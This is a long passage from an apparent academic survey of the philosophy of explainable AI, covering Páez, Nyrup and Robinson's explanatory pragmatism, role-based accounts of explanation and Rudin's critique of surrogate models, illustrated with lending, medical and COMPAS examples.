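Psychologists also distinguish mechanistic from functional understanding. In an example from Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, someone with a mechanistic understanding of an alarm clock knows that it beeps because a circuit has closed, while someone with a functional understanding knows that it beeps because its owner wanted to wake up at that time. For an AI model, functional understanding means knowing what the model is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. This kind of understanding is easier to acquire, and people often prefer it. It also suits methods such as LIME, which ignore the model's mechanism.

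A supporter of a pragmatic turn might be expected to welcome this. Páez instead argued that explainable AI should not settle for purely functional understanding, which he compared to trusting a model "as one trusts a reliable oracle". He raised three objections:

- Accuracy on past data does not show that a model will stay accurate when the data change, a problem known as dataset shift.
- Methods that aim at functional understanding are more likely to follow users' preferences and expectations, and so to oversimplify.
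- If all that is known about a model is how accurate it has been, nobody can decide who is to blame for a harmful decision.

He made an exception for book and film recommendations, where mistakes cost so little that looking for a mechanism isn't worth the effort.

The objections about dataset shift and blame apply to people who know only how accurate a model has been. But functional understanding, as Páez describes it, also includes knowing how outputs vary with inputs, which people can learn without an account of the mechanism. LIME, which he counts as functional, showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, a pattern unlikely to hold for text from elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals showed that predicted grades depended on race, which an investigator would want to know.

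Knowing a model's mechanism would not settle the question of dataset shift either. In the pneumonia example, a complete description of the model's calculations would not have revealed the problem to someone who didn't know how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

The objection about oversimplification applies to surrogate models too. Páez admitted that they can give people a false sense that they understand.

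### Does changing the inputs count as counterfactual reasoning?

Many post-hoc methods let users change an input and see what happens to the output. Páez wrote that this is "not genuine counterfactual reasoning" because it gives users only generalisations from a few cases. He held that true counterfactual reasoning is "purely theoretical" and draws on knowledge of how the model works. This position is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim in the paper that manipulating levers, buttons and input variables is an obvious source of causal knowledge.

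The stricter lender requires an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10. The refused applicant, who has an income of 35 and a debt of 12, does not know this rule. The applicant tries higher incomes with the same debt, then lower debts with the same income, and the lender refuses every time. A lender that refused everybody would give the same results, so Páez is right that a few trials are a weak basis for a general conclusion.

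But the applicant learned the answer to one counterfactual question from each trial. They now know, for example, that this lender would have refused an income of 60 with a debt of 12. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, running it is at least as good a way to answer such a question as using any theory.

Trials can also support a general conclusion if the applicant knows something about the form of the rule. Suppose they know that the lender sets a minimum income and a maximum debt, both in whole thousands. They also know that the lender approves an income of 50 with a debt of 5, but refuses if the income is 35 or the debt is 12. The minimum income must then be between 36 and 50, which leaves 15 possibilities. By testing the middle of the remaining range each time, the applicant can find it in four trials. The maximum debt must be between 5 and 11, and three more trials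 will find it. After these seven trials, the applicant can predict the lender's decision on any application.

The applicant needed both the trials and the assumption about the rule, so Páez is right that theory matters but wrong to contrast it with tinkering. His preferred surrogate models also depend on tinkering, since a developer typically builds one by running the opaque model on many inputs and fitting a simpler model to the outputs. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024), he still says that users cannot generalise from such trials in any obvious way, but he grants in a footnote that developers can use them as cumulative evidence about which features matter. He adds only that a global surrogate is more systematic.

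Páez raises another objection in *Axe the X in XAI* (2024). Many counterfactual methods change one input and hold the rest fixed, although in real life the inputs affect each other. An applicant might take a second job to raise their income, then have to borrow money for a car to get there. Running the model shows what it would output for any combination of income and debt, but not which combinations the applicant could bring about. This is a serious problem for anyone who gives advice based on counterfactuals, but Páez concedes that surrogate models do not supply the missing causal information by themselves either.

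### From explainable to understandable AI

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposed replacing the word "explainable" and speaking of "understandable AI". He was replying to Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who had argued that complexity never makes anything unexplainable, and that four standard philosophical theories of explanation apply to neural networks. Páez disagreed that any of the four does. Hempel's theory, for example, requires general laws, but the weights of a trained network are facts about a single artefact. He also thought it would be arbitrary to stipulate a new definition of explanation for machine learning. In his view, the various methods share the aim of providing understanding.

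In 2019 Páez described understanding as a mental state. By 2024 he judged it by what people can do, following the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. People understand more of a phenomenon if they can make more of these inferences, and more precisely. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski deny that understanding is a special mental state, because we judge whether people understand something by how they perform, not by looking into their minds. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide, since people often overestimate how much they understand.

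Ylikoski (2009) had already called understanding "a behavioral concept" in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, also judges understanding by its practical effects, but applies the test to people's representations and still treats understanding as a cognitive achievement. De Regt adds that standards of intelligibility change. In the seventeenth century, people thought a theory of motion was intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's success they accepted gravity acting at a distance.

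Páez lists other signs of understanding, such as being able to fix a system, improve it, profit from it or game it. These criteria have the advantage that researchers can test them. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants who saw only counterfactuals were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the factor behind a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. He takes this as evidence for global methods. But participants who saw rules did better only at identifying the factor. They were no better at predicting new advice, and prediction is closer to the what-if ability that Páez equates with understanding.

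### Is success in use compatible with the earlier argument?

"Success in using the system" could simply mean getting good results. A doctor who accepts every output of an accurate model may achieve that without understanding anything about the model. By this standard, the oracle that Páez warned against in 2019 would also count as a success. The abstract that Páez (2024) first posted for *Axe the X in XAI* ruled out this reading by adding that success lies "in drawing correct inferences from it". A later version omits these words, though the chapter still relies on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's what-if inferences.

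Even on this stricter reading, the test does not exclude functional understanding. The applicant who found the lender's two limits can say how any different income or debt would change the decision, though they know nothing about the software that applies the rule. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, they understand a lot about the lender's decisions.

Páez's account of objectual understanding has moved in the same direction. In 2019 he equated a mechanistic understanding of a decision with a local objectual understanding of the model. In the paper on toy surrogate models, he says that people understand a model when they grasp its "functional structure", and that simple surrogates contain no information about the algorithm or the hardware. The best way to reconcile the two positions is to read the 2019 argument as an objection to relying on past accuracy or on a handful of local trials.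 He can then accept functional understanding when it covers the whole model, though this objection is narrower than the one he made in 2019.

He also requires that users be able to connect the model's inputs and outputs to what they know about the world, through expert knowledge or common sense. This requirement helps with dataset shift. A doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma could then see what was wrong with the pneumonia model.

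The problem of accountability remains because, as Páez acknowledges, many different surrogates can match a model equally well while using different features. If one surrogate of a lending model used postcode and another used income, an investigator could not tell from their accuracy which feature the lender's model relied on. Either surrogate might still help an applicant predict the lender's decisions.

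His examples make this problem harder to see. One is a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet it performed about as well as random forests (models that combine many decision trees) that used 64 features. This shows that a simple model may be able to replace an opaque one. But Jung and colleagues fitted the checklist to court data, not to the outputs of a forest, so it doesn't explain how the forests reached their decisions.

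Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that classified patients by their risk of diabetes. In a user study, people correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a list of rules. A patient could also use it to see that cholesterol and smoking together affect the classification. But the tree performed worse than the forest, so a patient who reads it correctly may still be wrong about what the forest would predict.

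## How can explainability be defined for an audience and a purpose?

If people understand a model to the extent that they can draw correct inferences about it, we still need to specify which inferences matter. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to make different inferences than a doctor who wants to use it. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) therefore defines explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. Nyrup and Robinson wanted computer scientists, doctors, regulators and ethicists to share this definition, because people in these fields can disagree about whether a system is explainable without noticing that they have different users and uses in mind.

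### What the definition requires

For Nyrup and Robinson, something is explainable to the extent that an explainer can give an audience the information it needs to draw certain inferences. The inferences that count are those that serve the purposes at issue in a conversation. The definition has six terms:

- The *phenomenon* is what needs explaining, such as a model, a single prediction or a system that combines several models.
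- The *explainer* is a person, who may use a tool such as LIME, or a program that generates explanations on its own.
- The *audience* is the person or group the explanation is for.
- The *inferences* are the conclusions about the phenomenon that the audience has to be able to draw.
- The *purposes* are what the audience has to be able to achieve with those conclusions.
- The *context* is the conversation in which somebody claims that the phenomenon is or is not explainable. It determines which purposes count.

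The definition combines two views from the philosophy of science. According to the communicative view, explaining is something people do for one another. Supporters of this view think that other uses of the word, as when a cold "explains" a sore throat or the germ theory "explains" infections, derive from cases like a doctor explaining how a vaccine works. An explanation is good if it would give an attentive audience the understanding it needs. Nyrup and Robinson follow Wilkenfeld in setting no general limits on an explanation's form or the kind of information it contains.

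The inferentialist view of understanding, which resembles Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's, is that people understand something if they can draw the relevant conclusions from what they know about it. Someone who has read that overheating breaks components does not understand computers if they can't work out why a computer has stopped.

The purpose determines which conclusions are relevant. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a man called Mo who says he understands his fridge, meaning he can use it to keep food fresh. When the fridge breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because he now has repairs in mind. Whether Jill understands the fridge then depends on whether she could repair it, even if she doesn't want to. The purpose comes from Mo, who is making the claim, not from Jill, whom it is about.

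Nyrup and Robinson suggest testing a claim that a system is explainable by asking who has to understand it and why, which inferences those people need to draw, what information would let them do so, and who is supposed to provide it. Suppose the stricter lender, which sets limits on both income and debt, claims that its decisions are explainable to applicants. It tells everyone it refuses which of their figures counted against them. This is enough for applicants to catch errors in their files, because they can infer which entries to check. But it is not enough to help them get a loan next time, because they cannot infer how much more they would have to earn or how much debt they would have to repay. The lender and a consumer group could therefore disagree about whether the decisions are explainable and both be right, if they have different purposes in mind.

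The definition does not settle which purpose matters more, so the lender and the consumer group may still disagree about that after they have said what they mean by explainability. The definition also allows for remedies other than more information. The lender could use a simpler rule, or somebody could teach applicants how lending works.

### Five obstacles

Nyrup and Robinson list five things that can stop an audience from drawing the inferences it needs:

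- *Secrecy*: the explainer has the information but may not or will not share it, for example because it is a trade secret.
- *Technical illiteracy*: the audience does not know the vocabulary, such as what it means to "optimise" a model for a goal.
- *Complexity*: the audience can follow the information but there is too much of it to reason with in the time available.
- *Inadequate semantic mapping*: the audience can reason about the model's calculations but cannot relate them to anything else it knows.
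- *Lack of domain knowledge*: the audience knows what the model's inputs stand for but does not know enough about that part of the world.

Semantic mapping and domain knowledge are easy to confuse, so Nyrup and Robinson invented an example. A system predicts traffic jams from surveillance camera images. Its developers find that it predicts a jam at junction J58 by a simple linear rule: the more activity in a certain group of pixels, the more likely the jam.

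If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, nobody can say what they represent. The rule is simple, but it has no semantic mapping, so it does not help anyone understand why the predictions are right.

If the pixels all show the turn-off onto R15, a main road that leads to J58, the rule makes sense. A traffic engineer can also work out when the rule might fail, such as when roadworks divert traffic from R15 around the junction.

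If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, the engineer knows what they represent but lacks the domain knowledge to tell how the car park relates to J58. The engineer therefore cannot say whether the predictions would still be reliable if the car park closed.

The car-park rule would meet two of Lipton's standards for transparency, because anyone can work through the calculation and its input has an intuitive meaning. But the engineer can't use it to judge when to rely on the system. A model can therefore be transparent in these senses and still be hard to explain for a particular purpose.

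### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson tried their definition on a medical model that Song and colleagues published in 2018. The model predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will regain consciousness within 12 months, and a military hospital in Beijing has used it in its daily work. It is a linear function of nine features, some clinical (the cause of the injury, the patient's age and how long the condition has lasted) and the rest from brain scans.

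On data from outside the training set, including patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, the model was right 88% of the time. It correctly predicted the recovery of seven out of eight patients whom doctors had scored below 7 for signs of consciousness. Families could legally withdraw life support from patients with scores that low, so a wrong prediction could lead to a patient's death.

Song and colleagues wrote that the model had good interpretability, which would "reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors". They had grounds for saying so, because the model is simple and they could estimate how much each feature contributed. Neuroscientists already use the same features to describe the brain, and earlier studies had linked some of them to disorders of consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson asked whether this kind of interpretability is enough for three purposes.

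The first is *further research*. Neuroscientists need to compare the model with other findings and work out what it implies, which they can do easily. For example, one of the model's features is activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is most active when a person is not doing a task. An earlier study had found that this network and one that is active during tasks were negatively connected only in healthy people and in patients who recovered. The model is therefore highly explainable for researchers. Nyrup and Robinson add that a perfect fit with existing concepts might even be a drawback in research, since scientists often use machine learning to find unexpected correlations.

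For *deployment*, suppose a physician must decide whether a new hospital should use the model at once or wait for tests on its own patients, who differ from those in Beijing and Guangzhou. She needs to infer whether the same correlations will hold there. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants, inflammation, Alzheimer's disease and meditation experience all affect activity in the default mode network. If these are more common among the new hospital's patients, the model's predictions may be wrong, but neuroscientists do not yet know enough to tell. The model may also fail for one group without lowering its overall accuracy much. If accuracy fell to 60% for one patient in ten and stayed at 88% for the others, the overall figure would still be about 85%. Nyrup and Robinson judge the model only partly explainable for this purpose.

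In *clinical reasoning*, a physician has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme associated with recovery. One patient scores 18 on the model but tests negative, while another scores 13 and tests positive. Which patient should have priority for treatment depends partly on whether the enzyme and the model measure the same thing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a positive prediction is four times as likely in patients who recover as in those who don't, and a positive blood test is three times as likely. A patient who starts with an even chance of recovery gets both positive results. If the results are independent among patients with the same outcome, the odds of recovery rise to 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. If the blood test only reflects information the model has already used,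 it adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

Hospitals could measure such overlaps, but ten kinds of evidence already make 45 pairs to measure. Physicians could instead reason about the overlap if they knew which biological processes produce each result. They also need practice with a model, because much clinical judgement is tacit and they learn how far to rely on the model partly by working with it. One hospital had two specially trained nurses interpret its sepsis-detection tool. So the model is not fully explainable for clinical reasoning either.

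Under this definition, the same model can be explainable for one purpose and not for another. This helps identify the right remedy. The physician at the new hospital can already see everything the model does, so a better method for analysing it would not help her. But the definition also stretches the word "explainable". A discovery in neuroscience could make the same model more explainable, and a blood test that uses no AI would raise the same problem at a new hospital. The conclusion about deployment also depends on assuming that the physician must decide before anyone tests the model on local patients. If the hospital could wait, a test would show how accurate the model is there without explaining why.

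### Who sets the purpose?

Other researchers had already tied explainability to an audience. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. Creators build or own the system. Operators enter the inputs and receive the outputs, and executors use the outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. In a bank, the operator may be the employee who deals with the applicant, and the executor may be a more senior colleague.

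A person's role determines what they want from an explanation. Creators want to improve the system, executors want to make good decisions, and decision-subjects may want to challenge those decisions. These goals can conflict. An applicant who was refused a loan may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owner to ultimately decide how much to explain to people in each role.

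Roles are not always obvious. When a medical system recommends a treatment, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the doctor or the patient is the executor, and they note that the role may pass to relatives if the patient cannot decide. An unconscious patient's relatives would therefore be an important audience for the recovery model, although the three purposes above concern only scientists and physicians.

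In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) works out what people in each role need to know. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person can cite to explain what the system does, so they differ by role. A bank teller has to know the format for entering a date of birth. The colleague who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An examiner has to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with risk.

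Zednik uses David Marr's theory of explanation in cognitive science to sort these needs. What-questions are about which output the system produces for each input, and why-questions are about which regularity in the world this pattern follows. He illustrates the difference with a well-known but probably untrue story. A neural network learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy tanks, but its correct answers depended on the weather, because the friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Zednik assigns what-questions mainly to operators, and why-questions to executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects.

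This division is too rigid. A refused applicant who wants to reapply has to know what incomes and debts the lender would accept, which is a what-question. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly objects that an applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the lender refused her and how its system works internally. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based frameworks for treating roles as fairly static and for confusing what people know with what they need. An auditor, for example, may want as much detail as a developer while knowing much less about machine learning.

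Buchholz therefore considers the topic (what is to be explained) and the goal (why it is to be explained) as well as the audience, which he calls the stakeholder. Together, these three determine which methods, or instruments, are suitable. He relies on a principle of instrumental rationality, under which people ought to adopt certain means to a given end if and only if those means further it. The table applies his scheme to LIME, counterfactual explanations and two methods that produce sentences.

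| Instrument | Topic | Stakeholder | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions in one part of the data | Operators and executors | Trust |
| Counterfactual explanations | How outputs depend on inputs | Decision-subjects | To inform, to allow a challenge, to show how to get a better result |
| Sentences naming the visible features that set a bird apart from similar species | How outputs depend on inputs | Operators and executors | Trust |
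| Sentences based on what a self-driving car's network attends to | The system's internal state | Operators and executors | To let people predict what the car will do |

A method may serve one goal in the last column and fail another. Buchholz concludes from the debate about counterfactual explanations that they suit an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, but not one who wants to know how to reverse it, because they ignore how the inputs affect each other in real life. His principle is better for ruling methods out than for picking one, because several will usually serve the same goal, as he accepts. The principle also can't be used to establish whether a method furthers a goal, which is an empirical question.

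The accounts differ in where the purpose comes from. Tomsett and colleagues equate it with what people in a given role want. Buchholz takes it as given, and in his examples the researchers who develop a method specify it. Nyrup and Robinson let whoever claims or denies that a system is explainable choose the purpose. They point out that arguments about explainability are often about what an audience should be able to do, regardless of what it wants. A busy doctor may not care how a prediction could go wrong, but a regulator can still insist that she be able to find out.

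Nyrup and Robinson make this criticism of role-based accounts in general, but it applies less to Zednik's account, in which a person's duties determine what they need to know. For example, an examiner has to be able to detect discrimination whether or not they care about it.

### Could anything count as an explanation?

If the person making the claim can choose any purpose, almost anything might count as a good explanation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this problem for van Fraassen's theory in 1987, and Nyrup and Robinson adapt one of their examples. An AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose the relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Telling them about the position of the stars might serve this purpose well, and Nyrup and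 Robinson accept that it would then be a good explanation.

They deny that this makes the standard arbitrary. A person of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once the speaker has made the comparison clear, there is a fact about who is tall. Similarly, once the purpose is clear, there is a fact about whether some information helps the audience draw the inferences it needs.

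Nyrup and Robinson also think the astrology example is unusual, because relatives normally want a story that is true as well as coherent, and astrology cannot give them one. A critic can also object to the purpose itself, because offering relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson consider this a stronger criticism than insisting that astrology never explains anything. They also want to allow for the view that a dying patient may sometimes need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

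This answers the charge that the definition provides no standard, but people could still choose an easy one. Calling a system explainable is usually praise, and a company could earn that praise by naming a purpose that is easy to serve. Song and colleagues said they wanted to reassure physicians and scientists, and a false account can be as reassuring as a true one. Nyrup and Robinson reached their critical conclusions by replacing reassurance with three more demanding purposes, but their definition did not require this.

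Nyrup and Robinson write that a good explanation enables people to draw the necessary inferences "competently". They could improve this definition with a small change, by requiring the inferences to be correct, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do. Astrology would then fail in every context, because the relatives cannot learn anything correct about the patient's brain or the model from the stars. A meaningful but untrue story would no longer count as an explanation, though a doctor could still offer one as a comfort if they thought it right.

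### Is functional understanding enough?

Páez argued in 2019 that explainable AI should not settle for purely functional understanding, except where mistakes do little harm. Nyrup and Robinson do not use the term, but Mo's everyday understanding of his fridge fits it. He knows what the fridge is for and how to use it, which is all he needs to keep food fresh. Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, functional understanding is sufficient whenever it supports the inferences that the purpose requires.

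Part of the disagreement is about which kind of understanding matters. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) distinguishes explanatory understanding, roughly the grasp of a correct explanation, from objectual understanding and from pragmatic understanding, roughly the ability to do something. Páez (2019) wanted objectual understanding of the model. Nyrup and Robinson are closer to the pragmatic kind, but they focus on the ability to draw inferences.

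In high-stakes cases the two positions can lead to the same conclusion. Páez would agree that the physician at the new hospital needs to know more than how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, since he worried about what happens when the data change. But she already knows the model's mechanism, which is a sum of nine terms, and lacks knowledge of the mechanisms in her patients' brains. Requiring her to understand the model's mechanism would therefore not have helped, whereas asking which inferences she needs to draw reveals the gap in her knowledge.

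### From information to interaction

The 2022 definition treats explanation as a transfer of information from the explainer to the audience. The recovery model example shows the limits of this view, because physicians learn how to weigh the model's predictions partly through practice and discover along the way what else they need to know. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the framework to treat explanation as an interaction instead.

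Nyrup and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. They draw on activity theory, a psychological approach to studying how people use tools to pursue goals in a social setting, and on research into AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. Their cases concern feature attribution, interface design and classroom teaching about AI.

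An interaction can also change the purpose of an explanation. An applicant who was refused a loan might start by asking how to improve her chances, learn that the lender has recorded a debt she has already repaid, and decide to contest the refusal instead. An evaluator who fixed the purpose in advance would miss the most useful result, which is that she found the error. If every applicant gets the same message, researchers can list the inferences it should support and test whether people draw them. This is harder when applicants ask their own questions, because each may end up with different information and a different goal.

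Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, take a more radical position and reject three assumptions they find in much of the field: that what needs explaining exists inside the model, that researchers can discover at least some of it there, and that the explanation tool and its user have a negligible effect on it. Their alternative comes from the theorist Karen Barad, who built on Niels Bohr's idea that what an experimenter observes in quantum physics depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad concluded that observer and observed are not separate before the observation.

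Morreale and colleagues propose that explanations emerge from a particular encounter between a model, people, datasets, explanation tools and a social setting. In their introduction, they write more cautiously that explanations "might, after all, not reside within the model". They recommend interfaces that present several explanations, even contrasting ones, for users to negotiate, and illustrate this with an imagined text-to-music program.

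They are right that the tool matters. For the stricter lender's refusal, Shapley scores assign equal responsibility to income and debt, while a derivative gives both a score of zero. But both results follow from the lender's rule, and anyone who repeats either calculation will get the same result. The lender would have refused the application even if nobody had asked for an explanation.

Nyrup and Robinson can therefore say that the audience and purpose determine which facts about a model are worth telling, without saying that the facts themselves depend on who asks. An auditor needs this distinction. If a lender's decisions change when only the applicant's race changes, that is true no matter who runs the test.

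## Can an inaccurate account of a model give understanding?

An explanation of a model can be wrong, because some facts about the model are the same no matter who asks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explanations of opaque models always get some of these facts wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she therefore urged courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions to use models that people can follow directly. Several philosophers agree that these explanations are inaccurate but think they can still be useful, since scientists also learn from models that are not strictly true.

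### Why a surrogate must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. She argues that if a surrogate reproduced the original model perfectly, people could use it instead. So if they still need the original, the surrogate must differ from it for some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the surrogate nor the model it is meant to explain.

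A surrogate can match a model's decisions 90% of the time and still omit one of the model's conditions. The stricter lender from the earlier examples approves anyone with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10, both in thousands. Suppose a surrogate approves anyone with an income of at least 40, regardless of debt. Out of 100 applicants, 60 meet both conditions, 30 earn too little, and 10 earn enough but owe too much. The surrogate is wrong only about the last 10, so it agrees with the lender 90% of the time.

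All of its errors are among the 70 approvals it predicts, so its predictions of refusal are always right. A user who knew this could rely on those predictions completely. Rudin's conclusion about trust therefore holds only for users who don't know where the errors are.

But the surrogate can predict a decision correctly and still mislead an applicant about how to change it. For an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12, it correctly predicts a refusal but wrongly implies that an income of 40 would be enough for approval.

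Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can match the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. Only someone with access to the program could check whether it uses race, and its owner keeps it secret.

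The surrogate may still have revealed something important, because scores can differ between racial groups even if a program does not use race. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they describe how the outputs relate to the features, not how the program calculates those outputs.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates, which stand in for a model across a range of inputs, but not to every post-hoc explanation. "The lender would have approved you with an income of 40 and a debt of 10" is true, though it leaves out most of the lender's rule. She objects that partial accounts of this kind may omit too much. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so the map for "husky" cannot explain why the network chose that label.

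### When a simpler model is available

Rudin also has to show that interpretable models can be accurate enough to replace opaque ones, because the flaws of surrogates do not show that anything better exists. She reports that interpretable models are often accurate enough when the inputs have natural meanings, as in criminal records or credit files. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well.

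The shorter model has practical advantages too. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A judge who can read the model can also see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

She also draws on her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading the results, spotting errors in the data and trying again. Its most accurate models were simple.

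This evidence is weaker for images, where Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She grants that some high-stakes application might require a black box, although she had not come across one. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) add that a complete explanation of an accurate interpretable model would usually still be too much for a person to understand. The three-rule model is short enough to understand completely, but a list of three hundred rules would not be. So people often have to choose between an imperfect account of a model and no account at all.

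### True enough for a purpose

Factivity is the philosophical term for the requirement that an explanation be true. Without it, Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning would count as good explanations. Most philosophers also apply it to understanding why something happened. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down.

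Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand why the bridge fell. Páez concludes that truth is too demanding a condition for understanding wherever people have to rely on idealised models, as he thinks they do in machine learning.

The homeowner is wrong about the cause itself, whereas the engineer may be exactly right that a certain beam was overloaded, and the errors in Newton's theory are far too small to matter for a bridge. The engineer's example therefore fits a more moderate view, which Páez also mentions, that only the central claims have to be true. The ProPublica surrogate would fail this condition if COMPAS does not use race, because the surrogate's central claim would then be false.

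Páez takes his own standard from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that a model can be "true enough". It may be approximately true, inaccurate only in ways that don't matter, or false only for cases nobody cares about. Whether it is true enough depends on what people want to do with it. The rule that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 40 is true enough for applicants who have no debts. A surrogate that uses race may be true enough to forecast COMPAS scores, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the program's developers of using race.

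Scientists call deliberate distortions of this kind idealisations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin directly by pointing out that scientists have never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. She judges a distortion by whether it serves as an idealisation or deceives people. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to answer the charge that post-hoc methods merely rationalise a model's outputs. He argues that an explanation can give adequate understanding without matching the model perfectly or using a similar algorithm.

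Unlike most scientific idealisations, a surrogate fitted by an algorithm departs from the original model in ways that nobody chose. A physicist who ignores air resistance has chosen what to leave out and can estimate how much it matters for a cannonball or a feather. The developer of a surrogate can find some of these departures by running both models on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, but this doesn't show whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the original.

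*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) also compares surrogates to scientific models, but as a warning. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering, and physicists know that it breaks down at very small and very large scales. The paper uses the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between properties of a scientific model that match the thing it represents, properties that do not, and properties not yet known to be either. A person who mistakes a surrogate for a description of the real system may rely on properties from all three groups without noticing.

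We can predict some of a surrogate's errors from its form. Suppose someone thinks an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they learn that it has three wings, they will still think it is a bee, because it has probably lost one. If it has two wings, they might decide it is a fly. They would accept that it is a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate gives each feature a single weight, so it cannot show that losing a second wing matters more than losing the first, or that legs and wings matter jointly.

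Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that experts who know where a surrogate is inaccurate can use it to answer many what-if questions, which a single explanation would not let them do. They object that researchers rarely test surrogates to find out where they are inaccurate, and that laypeople may therefore mistake a local approximation for a general truth. Páez quotes this passage with approval, so he agrees with them about what users of surrogates need to know, though he disagrees about whether surrogates are worth developing.

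### Can a network be too complex to explain?

Páez's case for relaxing the truth condition assumes that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's output. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject this assumption in *What is Interpretability?*, where they argue that making something more complex never makes it unexplainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis.

Erasmus and colleagues argue for the thesis by considering what happens when an explanation gets longer. An explanation of Hempel's kind deduces a fact from laws and particular conditions. Suppose someone replaces one of the laws with several more detailed laws that jointly imply it. The argument is now harder to follow, but its conclusion still follows from its premises, so it is still an explanation. Further replacements do not change this. They stress that they are not saying the longer explanation is as good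 as the shorter one.

For a network that classifies images, the explanation would list every weight and connection, the values of the input image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Together these imply the classification. Yunus Prasetya objected that the argument for the thesis left out Philip Kitcher's theory that explaining means unifying many phenomena, and that the thesis fails under that theory. Erasmus and Brunet defended the thesis against his objection.

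Páez replied that the thesis is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that people can always state a true explanation. He argued that they cannot do so for a neural network because nobody can make sense of how its weights relate to the features of the input, or verify what the weights are.

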